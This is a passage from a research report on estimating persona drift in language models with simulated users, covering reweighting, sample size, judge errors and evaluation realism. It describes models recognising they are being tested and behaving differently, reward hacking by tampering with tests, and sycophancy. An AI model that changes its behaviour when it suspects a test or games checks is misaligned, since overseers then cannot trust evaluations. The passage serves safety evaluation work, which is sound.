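Zhou and colleagues report an average over all tasks, which can hide differences like those Seshadri and colleagues found. In both studies, simulated customers made the target look somewhat better overall, and the size of the effect depended on which model played the customer. The studies used different targets, tasks and participants, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers. A researcher can't correct another result by subtracting the 5 or 14 points reported in these studies.

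Zhou and colleagues also calculated calibration errors, but they defined a task's difficulty by its average over all the simulated users, which reduces the effect of chance. Their three groups of people differed from one another by 0.081 (8.1 points). GPT-4o, the best simulated user by this measure, had an error of 0.096, only slightly more than the difference between the groups of people. But its communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 87.4 between the groups. GPT-5.1 came closest to people in how it reacted when things went wrong (88.1), but its calibration error was 0.172.

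The pattern extends beyond those two cases. Among the 12 general-purpose simulators in the main results, the average of the four behaviour scores correlates only weakly with the calibration error (about −0.2). Including the four trained simulators strengthens the correlation to about −0.65, mainly because two of them did badly on both measures. A very unrealistic simulated user can therefore distort the result, but among moderately realistic ones, a general similarity score is a poor guide to which will give the right answer. The score weights all four kinds of behaviour equally, although only some differences in behaviour affect the outcome.

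Correcting the known differences between simulated and real users can make the result worse. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment was small, and another prompt might succeed. Still, researchers who make simulated users terser or less polite need to measure the outcome again rather than assume it has improved.

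### Reactions to a good and a bad assistant

Matching people's behaviour with one assistant doesn't guarantee a match with another. Meshi and colleagues tested this with their shopping conversations, for which they had built one helpful assistant and one deliberately bad one. The bad assistant misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant details and searched a degraded catalogue. The researchers randomly sent it about a fifth of the shopping tasks, and participants did not know there were two versions.

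After each conversation, participants went back over it and reported how they had felt at each turn. With the bad assistant, the average frustration score was 0.16 instead of 0.06, and satisfaction was 0.23 instead of 0.38. The question for a simulated user is whether it changes in the same way. If *m* is any measure of the user's behaviour, such as how often the user rejects a suggestion, the error in the reaction is

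$$\bigl(m_{\text{bad}} - m_{\text{good}}\bigr)_{\text{simulated}} - \bigl(m_{\text{bad}} - m_{\text{good}}\bigr)_{\text{human}} .$$

Reaction error can be zero for a simulated user who is always slightly too friendly, and large for one who matches people perfectly with the good assistant.

The researchers call this *counterfactual validation*, because the simulated user talks to an assistant unlike the one that produced its examples. They compared three simulators. The first had only written instructions, including advice to leave when very annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. For this test, the second and third used only conversations with the good assistant.

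The simulator with only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The second simulator also adapted in the opposite direction, when it was given examples from the bad assistant and tested on the good one.

A discriminator would not have revealed this difference. Meshi and colleagues' trained discriminator gave conversations from all three simulators an average probability of 0.004 of being human. The three simulators were about equally easy to detect, but only two of them reacted plausibly to a worse assistant.

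The evidence for those reactions comes from a judge model that inferred frustration and satisfaction from the text. The judge's ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with what participants said they had felt, though outside human readers did no better. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. The conversations averaged fewer than four turns, and the study tested only one kind of bad assistant. The researchers note that they did not test an assistant with a different conversational persona, which is the case that matters most here.

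#### Why the reaction matters for drift

In a drift test, the target model's replies get worse or stranger partway through, and the user's reaction influences what happens next. A real user may ask what is wrong, repeat the original request, play along or leave. Suppose that after each out-of-character reply there is a probability *c* that the user brings the model back to its usual character and a probability *h* that the user leaves. If these stay constant, an episode of drift lasts on average

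$$\frac{1}{c+h}$$

replies. With invented values of 0.2 for both, the average is 2.5. A patient simulated user who corrects the model only 5% of the time and never leaves would produce episodes of 20 replies, if the dialogue is long enough. The model's tendency to slip in the first place is identical in the two cases.

A simulated user's reactions therefore affect the number of out-of-character replies more than they affect the turn at which drift first appears. Simulation can also make that number too low. Some people welcome the drift and encourage it, as the participants studied by Moore and colleagues sometimes did, and a simulated user who politely returns to the task would end such episodes early.

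A researcher could adapt the shopping experiment by having people and simulated users talk to two versions of the same target model. One version would behave normally, and the other would be instructed to slip mildly out of its role at a fixed turn. The researcher would count how many people and how many simulated users object, ignore the change, join in or stop. As in the study by Meshi and colleagues, participants should know beforehand that they are using an experimental system that may behave badly.

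### Evaluation awareness

An unrealistic user can also affect the result by letting the target model recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If the model then behaves differently, the researcher is not measuring how it behaves in ordinary use.

Let *e* be the share of test dialogues that the target recognises as tests, and *e*′ the share of deployment sessions that it mistakes for tests. Let *m*₁ be the rate of some behaviour when the target believes it is in a test, and *m*₀ the rate when it doesn't. If these two rates are the same in both settings, evaluation awareness shifts the measured rate by

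$$(e - e')(m_1 - m_0) .$$

For example, if a model recognises half of the test dialogues as tests and drifts in 5% of those but in 15% of the others, the measured drift rate is 10%. The rate in deployment is 15% if the model never mistakes real users for testers. There is no bias if the model recognises the test but behaves the same way. The test overestimates drift if recognition makes it more common, which could happen if the model treats an odd scenario as a game and plays along.

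These quantities are all hard to measure. Researchers can look for statements about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also ask a model to classify a finished transcript, but this shows only whether it can recognise the test when asked, not whether it did so unprompted. Williams and colleagues used both methods on GPT-5.2. When asked, the model classified every transcript from SWE-Bench, a public coding benchmark, as an evaluation, although its reasoning during those tasks had never mentioned an alignment test.

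The share *e*′ isn't zero either. In the same study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, apparently often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models the first messages of harmful WildChat conversations, and about 1% of the responses mentioned that the conversation might be a test.

### More realistic audits

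Kissane and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether a more realistic environment changes how the target model behaves. They gave real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to Petri's auditor, the model that plays the user and invents tool results. In five scenarios, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug so that a test would pass, and told it not to change the test. No honest fix could make the test pass. They looked for reward hacking, which here meant tampering with the test.

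The added material raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Ratings of single transcripts also improved, and the target less often mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate of reward hacking by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not change significantly. In a repeat of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model known for reward hacking, the rate rose slightly with more realism, but the error bars were large.

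This is weak evidence that realism doesn't matter. Each condition had 50 audits. If the true rate were about 20%, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two conditions would be almost 16 percentage points, even if all the audits were independent. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested. A win rate of 32.8% might be too low to create that much doubt.

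Their intervention improved the environment more than the user, so it provides little evidence about simulated users in ordinary chats. When they gave the auditor real user messages as inspiration for conversations about sycophancy, realism hardly improved. Real material also doesn't help much when the scenario itself is implausible. In a scenario about a model facing shutdown, the win rate was near zero even with the real material. A more plausible version of the story raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material then raised it only to 19.3%.

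*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a later method, *critique refinement*, that works on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts a message or tool result, the target model comments on how realistic it is, and the auditor revises it. The target then chooses the more realistic version. The process can run for several rounds and compare several drafts.

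The realism win rate roughly tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though it stayed below 50%. Verbalized evaluation awareness fell by about half. The target model also served as the judge of realism, so some of the gain may reflect bias in how that model rates messages. However, early trials with other judges also showed improvements.

With the refined conversations, overall scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. Both Claude models also showed more unprompted sycophancy, which is closer to persona drift than reward hacking is. The researchers suggest that the refined conversations were more gradual and less blatant. The Claude models may have given in more easily to such pressure, while GPT-5.5 may have received requests that were less harmful.

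If that is right, critique refinement changed both what the user asked for and how realistic the user was. A drift test would have the same problem if the more realistic user were also less insistent. A researcher would have to check that both versions of the dialogue put similar pressure on the target before attributing a change in drift to realism or evaluation awareness.

The same project also ran target models inside real coding programs, such as Claude Code, on 24 coding scenarios. This improved the realism win rate too, but the level of concerning behaviour stayed about the same, much as Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did in the experiment by Kissane and colleagues. The models also expressed evaluation awareness about as often as before, whereas this had become less common in that experiment.

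### Forecasts checked against deployment

All of these experiments compare one artificial situation with another, or with people playing a role. The strongest check is to predict a rate before looking at deployment and then measure it there. Deployment Simulation, by Williams and colleagues, is the best available standard for this. It regenerated single replies in recorded ChatGPT conversations with a new model and forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before the release. They revised them afterwards because they had improved the method, but before looking at the outcomes.

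The best-known result is about the direction of change. For nine kinds of prohibited content, the researchers could compare their method with "challenging prompts", a set of prompts on which earlier models had failed. The comparison covers three releases, two of which they analysed only in retrospect.

| Changes between releases | Deployment Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 correct (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
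| Smaller changes | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| All changes except extremism | 17 of 24 (71%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The first row matters most for a release decision because large changes are more important than small ones, but it has only 13 cases. The 95% intervals are roughly 64% to 100% for Deployment Simulation and 25% to 81% for the challenging prompts, and they would be wider if they accounted for the same categories appearing in several releases.

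Much of the advantage also comes from one category, extremism. No model produced any extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so these prompts gave no prediction in three cases, which the researchers counted as wrong. That is reasonable, since a test that never detects a failure can't show whether it is becoming more common. In the other categories, the two methods were almost equally accurate overall, but for large changes, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

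The forecasts of actual rates had mixed accuracy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. A much simpler method is to assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this method in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was not more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. It also had a better average score than the challenging prompts, but the researchers corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes, so they don't think that result confirms their original hypothesis.

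Three of the 20 categories are close to persona drift. The forecasts were too low for all of them.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Forecast | Rate of the previous model | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 |

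In each case, the previous model's rate would have been a more accurate estimate. One possible reason is that the new model wrote only the last reply, so it couldn't influence the user over several turns. The researchers say simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, and they trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. They don't separately explain the errors in these three categories.

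Deployment Simulation largely avoided evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional tests. Real user messages make this possible, but once the new model's reply differs from the old one, the recorded user's next message may no longer fit, so a long dialogue still needs a simulated user. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

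### A direct experiment on drift

A researcher can test whether a fault in the simulated user affects drift by running two versions of that user. The fault should be one that was large in the earlier comparisons and could plausibly influence the target, such as constant approval or a failure to object when the target slips. One version keeps the fault, and the other matches the reference logs on that behavior. Both use the same scenarios, target model, number of turns and scoring.

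The researcher then labels the users' messages again, because a new instruction can change more than the intended feature. If the less approving user also writes half as much, the researcher can't separate the effects of approval and length. Reading a few dialogues from each version will also show whether the simulated user has become a caricature.

Small experiments can easily miss an important effect. A researcher needs about 200 dialogues with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the drift rate from 20% to 10%. Showing that a fault hardly matters takes more dialogues. If the drift rate is around 15%, ruling out a difference of more than 5 percentage points takes almost 400 with each version, even if the two observed rates are identical. Using the same scenarios for both versions may reduce these numbers somewhat, but several dialogues from one scenario provide less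 information than the same number from separate scenarios.

Even a precise null result applies only to the range of realism tested. Two simulated users that are both far from real behaviour may produce the same drift because they share another fault. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend having people complete a subset of the tasks, with easy and hard ones from every domain, and reporting whether the target models keep the same ranking. To measure drift, some of these human sessions have to be long, and participants must be free to change the subject or leave. If two target models swap ranks when people replace the simulated users, the synthetic dialogues can't show which of the two drifts less.

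## Correcting a drift estimate for unrepresentative dialogues

In the Assistant Axis study of January 2026, Lu and colleagues found that persona drift in conversations with simulated users depended heavily on the topic. A test set whose mix of topics differs from real deployment can therefore give a badly wrong drift rate, but a researcher who knows the deployment mix can correct part of the error afterwards.

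The researchers recorded the internal activations of three target models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while each answered questions as itself and played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average activations for the characters to those for the default assistant. A reply's position on this axis measures how close the model is to its default character.

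Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users. Each target had 100 conversations with each simulated user in each of four domains (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI), with up to 15 turns per conversation. In coding and writing, the targets drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. In therapy and philosophy, they drifted much further from the assistant end of the axis, whichever model played the user. In a separate test, models whose first reply was far from that end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

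### Why the mix of messages matters

Across about 15,000 user messages per target, the latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis well but hardly predicted its change from the previous reply. The second result doesn't mean that messages have little effect, because the change depends on both the latest message and the one before it. In a conversation about a single topic, these two messages are usually similar, so the position changes little and much of the change is noise.

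Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models in their default character. The models moved away from it in response to messages that revealed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed the model to describe its own experience. In one case study, an opening message cast Qwen as a broker of insider information. Later how-to questions brought it back to its usual range, and it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns.

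If a reply's position depends mainly on the latest message, the average drift in a test set is roughly the average for each kind of message, weighted by how common that kind is. Doubling the share of confessional messages would then nearly double their contribution to the result. The evidence that position depends mainly on the latest message is only correlational. The analysis pooled all four domains, so some of its success may just reflect differences between domains such as therapy and coding, and the simulated users' messages depended on the earlier replies.

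To compare four domains, Lu and colleagues used equal numbers of conversations from each, and they published an average path for each domain instead of one overall rate. An average of the four paths would describe a population in which a quarter of conversations are philosophical discussions about AI.

### Reweighting to the deployment mix

To get a rate, the researcher first decides when a dialogue counts as drifted, for example when any reply falls below a fixed position on the axis. *Reweighting* then counts each kind of dialogue in proportion to its share of deployment:

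$$\hat{D}_{\text{reweighted}} = \sum_k p_k\,\hat{b}_k ,$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of kind *k* in deployment and *b̂*ₖ is the drift rate measured in synthetic dialogues of that kind. The figures in this example are invented.

| Domain | Drift rate in the test | Share of the test | Share of deployment | Weight per dialogue | Contribution to the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.3 points |
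| Writing | 2% | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 1.2 points |
| Therapy | 20% | 25% | 8% | 0.32 | 1.6 points |
| Philosophy | 25% | 25% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.5 points |

The four rates average 12% when weighted equally and 3.6% when weighted by the deployment shares. The second figure is only as accurate as those shares. If emotional conversations made up 2.9% of the total, as Anthropic reports, instead of the invented 8%, and writing made up the difference, the weighted rate would be 2.7%.

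The categories should describe what the user wanted at the start of the conversation, such as the stated goal or the first message. A target model that starts acting like a friend may draw personal confessions from someone who came for help with a spreadsheet. If the researcher classifies dialogues by the emotional content of all their messages, that dialogue moves into the emotional category because the model drifted, and reweighting then removes part of the effect under study.

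Weighting by several features at once, such as subject and role-play, soon leaves some combinations with no dialogues. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a way around this for panels of simulated consumers. The researcher trains a classifier to tell synthetic profiles from real ones by their recorded characteristics. If the classifier gives profile *i* a probability *e*ᵢ of being synthetic, the weight is

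$$w_i = \frac{1-e_i}{e_i} .$$

Profiles that are common among real customers but rare in the panel receive large weights. For dialogues, the classifier should see only the features that the researcher wants to balance. A good classifier with access to the full text would recognise almost every synthetic dialogue, so all the probabilities would be close to 1 and the weights would depend on tiny, unreliable differences between them.

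### What the weights cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few dialogues count for a great deal. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives as

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2} .$$

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, the 400 weights add up to 400 and their squares add up to about 731, so the effective sample size is 160,000/731, or about 219. The loss can be much larger. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* gives an example in which 10,000 simulated consumers have an effective sample size of only 100 after weighting.

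The effective sample size is a rule of thumb, since it ignores the fact that drift varies more in some domains than in others. With *n*ₖ dialogues of each kind, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{p_k^2\,\hat{b}_k(1-\hat{b}_k)}{n_k}} ,$$

or 1.9 percentage points here. Almost 80% of the variance comes from writing, the largest domain in deployment. Only two of its 100 dialogues drifted, and the exact 95% interval for 2 out of 100 runs from 0.2% to 7%. That uncertainty alone could put the overall rate anywhere from 2.5% to 6.6%.

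A better division of the same 400 dialogues would be about 77 for coding, 218 for writing, 83 for therapy and 22 for philosophy. These numbers are proportional to *p*ₖ√(*b*ₖ(1 − *b*ₖ)) and reduce the margin to 1.5 points. Therapy still gets more than twice its share of deployment, which is sensible as long as the weights correct for it later. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes the same practice at Pinterest. Sampling content in proportion to its views put about 80% of the sample in the band with the lowest risk scores. Pinterest therefore oversamples content with high scores, so that every band has at least 7% of the sample, and restores the true proportions in the calculation.

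#### False alarms weigh more after the correction

A judge model that labels drift makes mistakes, and reweighting can make them more important. If the judge detects a share *r* of drifted dialogues and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) relates the measured rate to the true rate θ by

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f} .$$

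With *r* = 80% and *f* = 2%, a measured rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of 12.8%, because missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel. A measured rate of 3.6% corresponds to a true rate of 2.1%, because false alarms matter far more than missed cases when the behaviour is rare.

In the example, the judge flagged three of 200 dialogues in coding and writing, and those three contribute 1.5 of the 3.6 points. All three could easily be chance false alarms, so someone should read their transcripts before anyone publishes the rate.

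### Dialogues missing from the test

Weights can only change the influence of dialogues that exist. Suppose that 1% of deployment sessions are longer than any dialogue in the test and that the 3.6% applies to the rest. The drift rate in the long sessions could be anything from 0% to 100%. If *u* is the untested share, the overall rate *D* must satisfy

$$(1-u)\,\hat{D} \;\le\; D \;\le\; (1-u)\,\hat{D} + u ,$$

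which gives bounds of about 3.6% and 4.6%. With 10% untested, they would be 3.2% and 13.2%. Sampling error comes on top of this.

The bounds also depend on whether the researcher counts sessions or replies. If the longest 1% of sessions contain 17% of all replies, and 3.6% of the replies in the other sessions are out of character, the share of all replies that are out of character could be from 3% to 20%.

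A high effective sample size does not show that the test covers every kind of session. If the test had no philosophical conversations, the weights of the other three domains could still look reasonable. The researcher has to look for kinds of session that occur in the reference logs but not in the test, and the logs may be missing some kinds too.

### Wrong behaviour within a domain

Accurate weights correct for an unrepresentative mix of dialogues but not for unrealistic behaviour by the simulated users. If real therapy conversations drifted in 10% of cases instead of 20%, the reweighted rate would be 0.8 points too high, and changing the weights would not reveal this error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are probably not fully realistic and recommend repeating the study with people.

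Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, made a closely related comparison, but measured particular traits rather than persona drift itself. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots based on Llama models, including two trained further on people's preferences. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile of that person's demographics and stated values, and talked to the same chatbots. The conversations covered emotional wellbeing, controversial subjects, personal values and any topic the user chose.

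A judge model rated the chatbots' replies as more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated when the user was simulated. The simulated users were also more sycophantic than real users (an average of 3.41 out of 10, against 1.18) and did more to build a relationship with the chatbot (4.43 against 2.22).

For conversations with at least three user messages, Kirk and colleagues tested whether each side's behaviour predicted the other's on the next turn. When people talked to chatbots, each side's sycophancy reinforced the other's. More sycophantic user messages were followed by more sycophantic replies (a coefficient of 0.151). With simulated users, the chatbot became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic message (−0.084). Attempts to build a relationship followed the same pattern, with coefficients of 0.139 for people and −0.084 for simulated users.

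A drift test with these simulated users might overestimate sycophancy at turn 3 and underestimate it at turn 30 because it missed the growth in between, so a single correction factor wouldn't work. This is an extrapolation, because the study's conversations lasted only a few turns. The study also used one model to simulate users, and the simulated users often discussed different subjects than people did, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the mix of topics. The simulated users did reproduce people's overall ranking of the four chatbots.

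#### Gaps that the labels conceal

The simulated participants were also much more alike than the real ones, most of all in conversations about emotional wellbeing. They preferred familiar debates, such as universal basic income, and avoided subjects that real participants raised, including abortion and immigration. A "therapy" category can therefore have the right weight and still contain too few kinds of distress.

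Repeating the test with other simulated users is a useful check, but the result applies only to the measure being checked. *FIGS* (2026) reports such a check for a multi-turn sycophancy test. Each assistant's failure rate stayed about the same whichever of three models played the user (38% to 42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example). On the benchmark's other main measure, failures rose steeply for all three assistants when a more capable model played the user.

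#### Simulated users who change during the dialogue

A persona assigned at the start may no longer describe the simulated user at the end. The simulated students studied by Leins and colleagues gradually lost their assigned traits over 28-turn conversations. Inserting the persona again reduced the rate of this drift by 35% to 38%, and instructions about specific behaviours reduced it by 87%, but nothing eliminated it. If a researcher weights these dialogues by the assigned persona, their late turns may count toward the wrong kind of user.

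The target model also influences the simulated user. In the dialogues created with *SPASM*, how clearly the simulated clients differed from one another depended mainly on the model answering them, not the model playing them. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) points out that two simulated users with identical personas can become different users under different experimental conditions. A difference in drift between two target models may therefore come partly from differences between their simulated users. Specifying the relevant traits in the persona from the start reduces this problem.

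### Conversations without a human

The model that plays the user may also pull the target toward its own habits. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* examines this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies fell in a region of embedding space typical of that model, whatever the topic. The researchers call these regions *attractors*.

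When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. The two models often shifted by different amounts. Along the line between the end points of the two self-debates, Claude Haiku moved on average 27% of the way toward its partner's end point, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, while the partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

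A target model in a drift test could likewise pick up flattery or self-reflection from the simulated user, and a judge would record this as drift. The debates are only indirect evidence, since both models had a position to defend and neither was asking for help. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern of drift with three different simulated users, so the peculiarities of one model can't explain their result. But all three were chat models, and reweighting can't remove an effect they all share.

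### Drift in recorded coding sessions

Researchers can avoid simulated users by measuring drift on recorded sessions. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in May, uses 57 long sessions donated by 29 people. The sessions have between 28 and 2,484 user turns, and most are programming sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI.

At chosen points, the researchers copied the session so far and asked a target model an unrelated question on the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect later measurements. A judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's manner). The *drift gap* is how much lower the model scored after the real session than after meaningless filler text of the same length.

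On one very long session, the gap between the filler and the real session was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. For example, a model that said it had no preference after the filler might name Python after the real session. Over all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165, and five judge models disagreed about whether it was positive or negative. The judges agreed more about which target models drifted more. A September extension found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

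The drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. For this measure, the kind of text in the conversation seems to matter more than its exact history or length, which fits the finding that the latest message largely predicts the target's position on the Assistant Axis. The pattern may not apply to every kind of drift, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw assigned personas fade over long dialogues.

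Lu and colleagues found only slight drift in coding, but they measured activations in short chats, while the other study's results came from direct questions after long agent sessions, so the two findings may not conflict. A researcher shouldn't apply a 1% rate from short synthetic chats to all coding. Agent sessions should be a separate category, and if the test includes none, they belong in the untested share *u*.

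With recorded sessions, the targets read transcripts in which another model had usually written the assistant's part, and the users never responded to the target's drift. The method can therefore show how real material affects a model, but not how the conversation would continue after the model drifts.

### Users who leave

Real users may react to drift by ending the conversation. Suppose 100 sessions reach turn 10 and the target model has drifted in 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 users and 20 of the other 80 then quit, 65 sessions continue, and the model has drifted in 5 of them, or about 8%. Anyone who looked only at turn 11 in the logs might think the model had recovered.

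Both figures are correct. Drift affected 20% of all users, but the model is out of character in only 8% of the conversations still going on. The second figure would stay at 20% if simulated users never quit.

Leaving can also make drift look more common than it is. If drift attracts people, perhaps only 5 of the 20 whose sessions drift leave early, while 60 of the other 80 finish their business and go. Drift is then present in 15 of the 35 remaining sessions, or 43%. Drift may have attracted the people studied by Moore and colleagues, whose conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages.

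Users who leave early also have less chance to see any drift at all. Let *h* be the probability that drift begins on any given turn and *l* the probability that the user leaves after a turn without drift. If both are constant, the share of sessions that ever drift is

$$\frac{h}{1-(1-h)(1-l)} .$$

With *h* = 2% and *l* = 30%, this share is 6.4%. If every test dialogue runs for 15 turns, the share is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. If a paper reports the per-turn rate at which drift *begins* in dialogues that haven't drifted yet, others can combine that rate with real leaving rates. The calculation assumes that users who leave would have been as likely to see drift on the next turn as those who stay.

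Prompted user simulators tend to continue conversations for too long. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat dialogues averaged 4.31 turns, while those with simulated users and no length limit averaged 6.45 to 8.62. An instruction about length brought the average down to 4.45, close to the real one, but a simulated user who leaves because of that instruction is not reacting to the assistant. In *SPASM*, the program that ends a dialogue checks for signs of closure, such as thanks or a goodbye, so it may miss a user who would have just closed the window.

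Session length is partly a consequence of drift, so weighting synthetic dialogues to match the lengths of real sessions doesn't correct the drift estimate. The simulated user needs a realistic probability of leaving after a good reply and after a bad one, and only observations of real users can provide these.

### How much a distance between distributions can tell

Total variation distance sets a limit on how far two drift rates can differ. Let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the probabilities of a complete dialogue *x*, including the target's replies, in deployment and in the test. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the dialogue contains drift and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the rates is

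$$E_Q[d] - E_P[d] = \sum_x \bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)\,d(x) .$$

This sum is largest when drift occurs in every dialogue that is more common in the test and in no others. It then equals the sum of all the positive differences *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size, which is the total variation distance. Hence

$$\bigl|E_Q[d] - E_P[d]\bigr| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) .$$

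If the distance between the synthetic and deployment dialogues is 0.6, a measured drift rate of 12% is compatible with any deployment rate from 0% to 72%. The two rates could be equal, for instance if the dialogues differed only in how users greet the assistant.

A discriminator can't supply a safe value for the limit either, because its accuracy only shows the minimum distance. To guarantee that two drift rates differ by no more than 2 points, the researcher would have to know that the distance is at most 0.02, but a test on 2,400 dialogues can barely detect a distance of 0.04.

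Knowing where drift occurs helps much more. If the drift rate of every kind of dialogue lies between *m* and *M*, and is the same for real and simulated users, the limit shrinks to

$$(M-m)\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) ,$$

where the distance is now the one between the two mixes of dialogue kinds. In the four-domain example, this distance is 0.40 and the rates run from 1% to 25%. The limit is 0.24 × 0.40, or 9.6 points, and the actual difference between 12% and 3.6% is 8.4 points.

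### Adding a sample of real users

The most direct remedy for unrealistic behaviour is to measure drift with real people in one or two domains. Suppose 12 of 100 real therapy conversations drift, compared with 20% of simulated ones. Replacing the 20% with 12% lowers the overall estimate from 3.6% to 3.0%. The margin of error on the 12% is more than 6 points, but it adds only half a point of uncertainty to the overall estimate because therapy is only 8% of deployment.

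Such a study needn't be expensive. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people each hold two ten-minute chats with a Llama model. After every user message, they used the model's activations to score six traits, including sycophancy and romantic tone. Paying participants $7 each cost about $1,700. Simulated users could be given the same tasks for comparison. But the instructions told participants to watch for changes in the chatbot's personality, so a study of how ordinary users respond to drift would need different instructions.

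Researchers can also correct the estimate with real deployment sessions, provided they draw them at random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that conversations often reach human graders because of a complaint or an automatic flag. If sessions with drift are twice as likely to be graded as those without, a true drift rate of 3.6% appears as about 7% among the graded sessions. Researchers can't tell from the graded sessions alone how strong this selection was or whether a correction for it has worked.

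### The likely direction of each bias

A researcher who can't correct an error can at least state whether it probably raises or lowers the drift estimate. Several of these judgments about direction are guesses, and some of the errors may cancel each other out.

| Mismatch in the synthetic dialogues | Likely effect on the drift estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Too many emotional or philosophical conversations | Too high | Measured with simulated users by Lu and colleagues |
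| Too many turns | Share of sessions that ever drift too high | Arithmetic, if drift can begin at any turn |
| No changes of subject | Drift lasts too long | Conjecture, with one supporting case study |
| No agent sessions or very long personal sessions | Probably too low | Conjecture; Ding and colleagues measured drift in agent sessions, but not its rate in deployment |
| User too flattering and too eager for a relationship | Sycophancy too high at first, with too little growth | Higher level and reversed feedback measured in short chats by Kirk and colleagues; effect on long-term drift is conjecture |
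| User stays after the model drifts | Too many out-of-character replies | Arithmetic, if real users tend to leave; how often they do is unknown |
| No users who enjoy and encourage drift | Too low | Conjecture |
| A model as the conversation partner | Either direction, depending on the model | Mutual influence measured in debates between models; no comparison with people |
| Target recognises the test | Either direction | Conjecture for persona drift |
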